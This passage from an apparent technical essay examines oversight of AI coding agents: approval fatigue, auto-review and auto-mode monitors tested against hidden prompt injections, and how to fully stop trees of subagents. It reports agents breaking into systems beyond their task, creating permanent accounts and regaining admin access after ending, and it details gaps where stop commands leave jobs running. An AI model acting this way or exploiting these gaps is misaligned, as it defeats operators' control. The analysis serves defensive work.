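A person can review an agent's actions instead of an automatic system, but people get tired of approving things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task. The experimenters replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about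 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. A user with eight subagents working at once would reach 50 requests much sooner.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers whose code is at risk. Real users approve 97% of requests, but this doesn't prove that the users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This may be partly because plans need changing more often, but the difference also suggests that people are better at judging one large decision than many small ones.

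Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

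Codex has a similar feature called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tested both products against instructions hidden in web pages and other material that the agents read. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19% of attempts without auto-review and 5.8% with it, so auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%. Against the newest Claude models, they succeeded in 0.09% of attempts without auto mode and in none with it. The test is good evidence that those models resist this kind of attack, but too few attacks succeeded without auto mode to show how much it helps. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

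OpenAI tested auto-review on a replay of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But a replay can't show what the agents would have tried after the first block, and OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged. Some of the groundwork may not have looked dangerous. In May, for example, agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

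### OpenAI's production scaffold

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often an agent working on ExploitGym breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary results, that rate fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its researchers' simple prompts with the scaffold and system prompt from its products, which tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

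If the result holds up, the effect is large for a change that requires no new training, and it suggests that users of OpenAI's products face much less of this risk than the incident implies. But OpenAI writes only that the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs, and it names the ChatGPT scaffold in one passage and the Codex scaffold in another. If the effect came mostly from the prompt rather than the scaffold, the protection depends on the model continuing to follow an instruction, which agents do less reliably over long runs.

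A 100-fold reduction can also leave substantial risk in a large group. If half of 20,000 agents would have broken into other systems under the simple prompts, the product version would reduce that to 0.5%, or 100 agents. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring hundreds of others into the attack.

### Stopping every part of a tree

Interrupting a single agent that waits for its commands to finish is usually simple. A tree of agents may also have subagents working in the background, programs they have started, scheduled jobs and a saved goal, any of which can continue or restart the work.

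In Hermes, the stop command ends background subagents and the workers they are waiting for, starting at the bottom of the tree. Each one returns the last text it produced, marked as interrupted. Hermes also shuts down any program that a subagent started, unless the subagent has handed it over to its parent. Scheduled jobs run separately, so they keep running after the stop command. Closing the desktop app or losing the connection doesn't stop the subagents. Closing the session does, but programs that the main agent started in the background keep running.

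Whether a subagent stays stopped after the software restarts depends on the product. Hermes doesn't resume a subagent that was running when its process ended. It records the outcome as unknown, because it can't determine what the subagent had already changed elsewhere. OpenClaw can send an interrupted subagent a message telling it to resume, and stops trying only if the same subagent keeps getting stuck. A user who restarts OpenClaw to stop a runaway agent might therefore set it running again.

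Claude Code does not give ordinary subagents the tool for scheduling a later wake-up, so the user has fewer places to check. Members of agent teams, however, still have the tools for creating scheduled jobs.

The order of these steps also matters. It is safer to pause or clear the goal first, then stop the subagents, then look for leftover programs and scheduled jobs. If the user stops the migration's eight subagents but leaves the goal active, the evaluator will find that some tests still fail and start another turn, in which the orchestrator can create eight more. In Hermes, each interrupted subagent's report also goes back to the parent as a new message, which can prompt it to try again. Clearing the goal is especially important in Claude Code, which restores an active goal when the user reopens the session.

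### Cleaning up

Stopping the migration halfway leaves some of the forty places converted, some untouched and perhaps a few half edited. If all the subagents were working in the same folder, the user has to sort out which changes belong together. Claude Code and Hermes can give each subagent its own copy of the project, though neither does so by default. The user can then keep or discard each subagent's work as a unit, but someone later has to merge eight sets of edits that may conflict. Hermes deletes a copy only if it can confirm that the copy contains no changes.

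Separate copies don't help with changes outside the project. Before OpenAI's package service failed in early July, agents had created a permanent account on it and installed add-ons that let them run commands there. Ending every agent would have left both in place. OpenAI had to revoke the agents' credentials and move to a clean copy of the service. On 19 July, other agents regained administrator access using material left behind by agents that had since ended.
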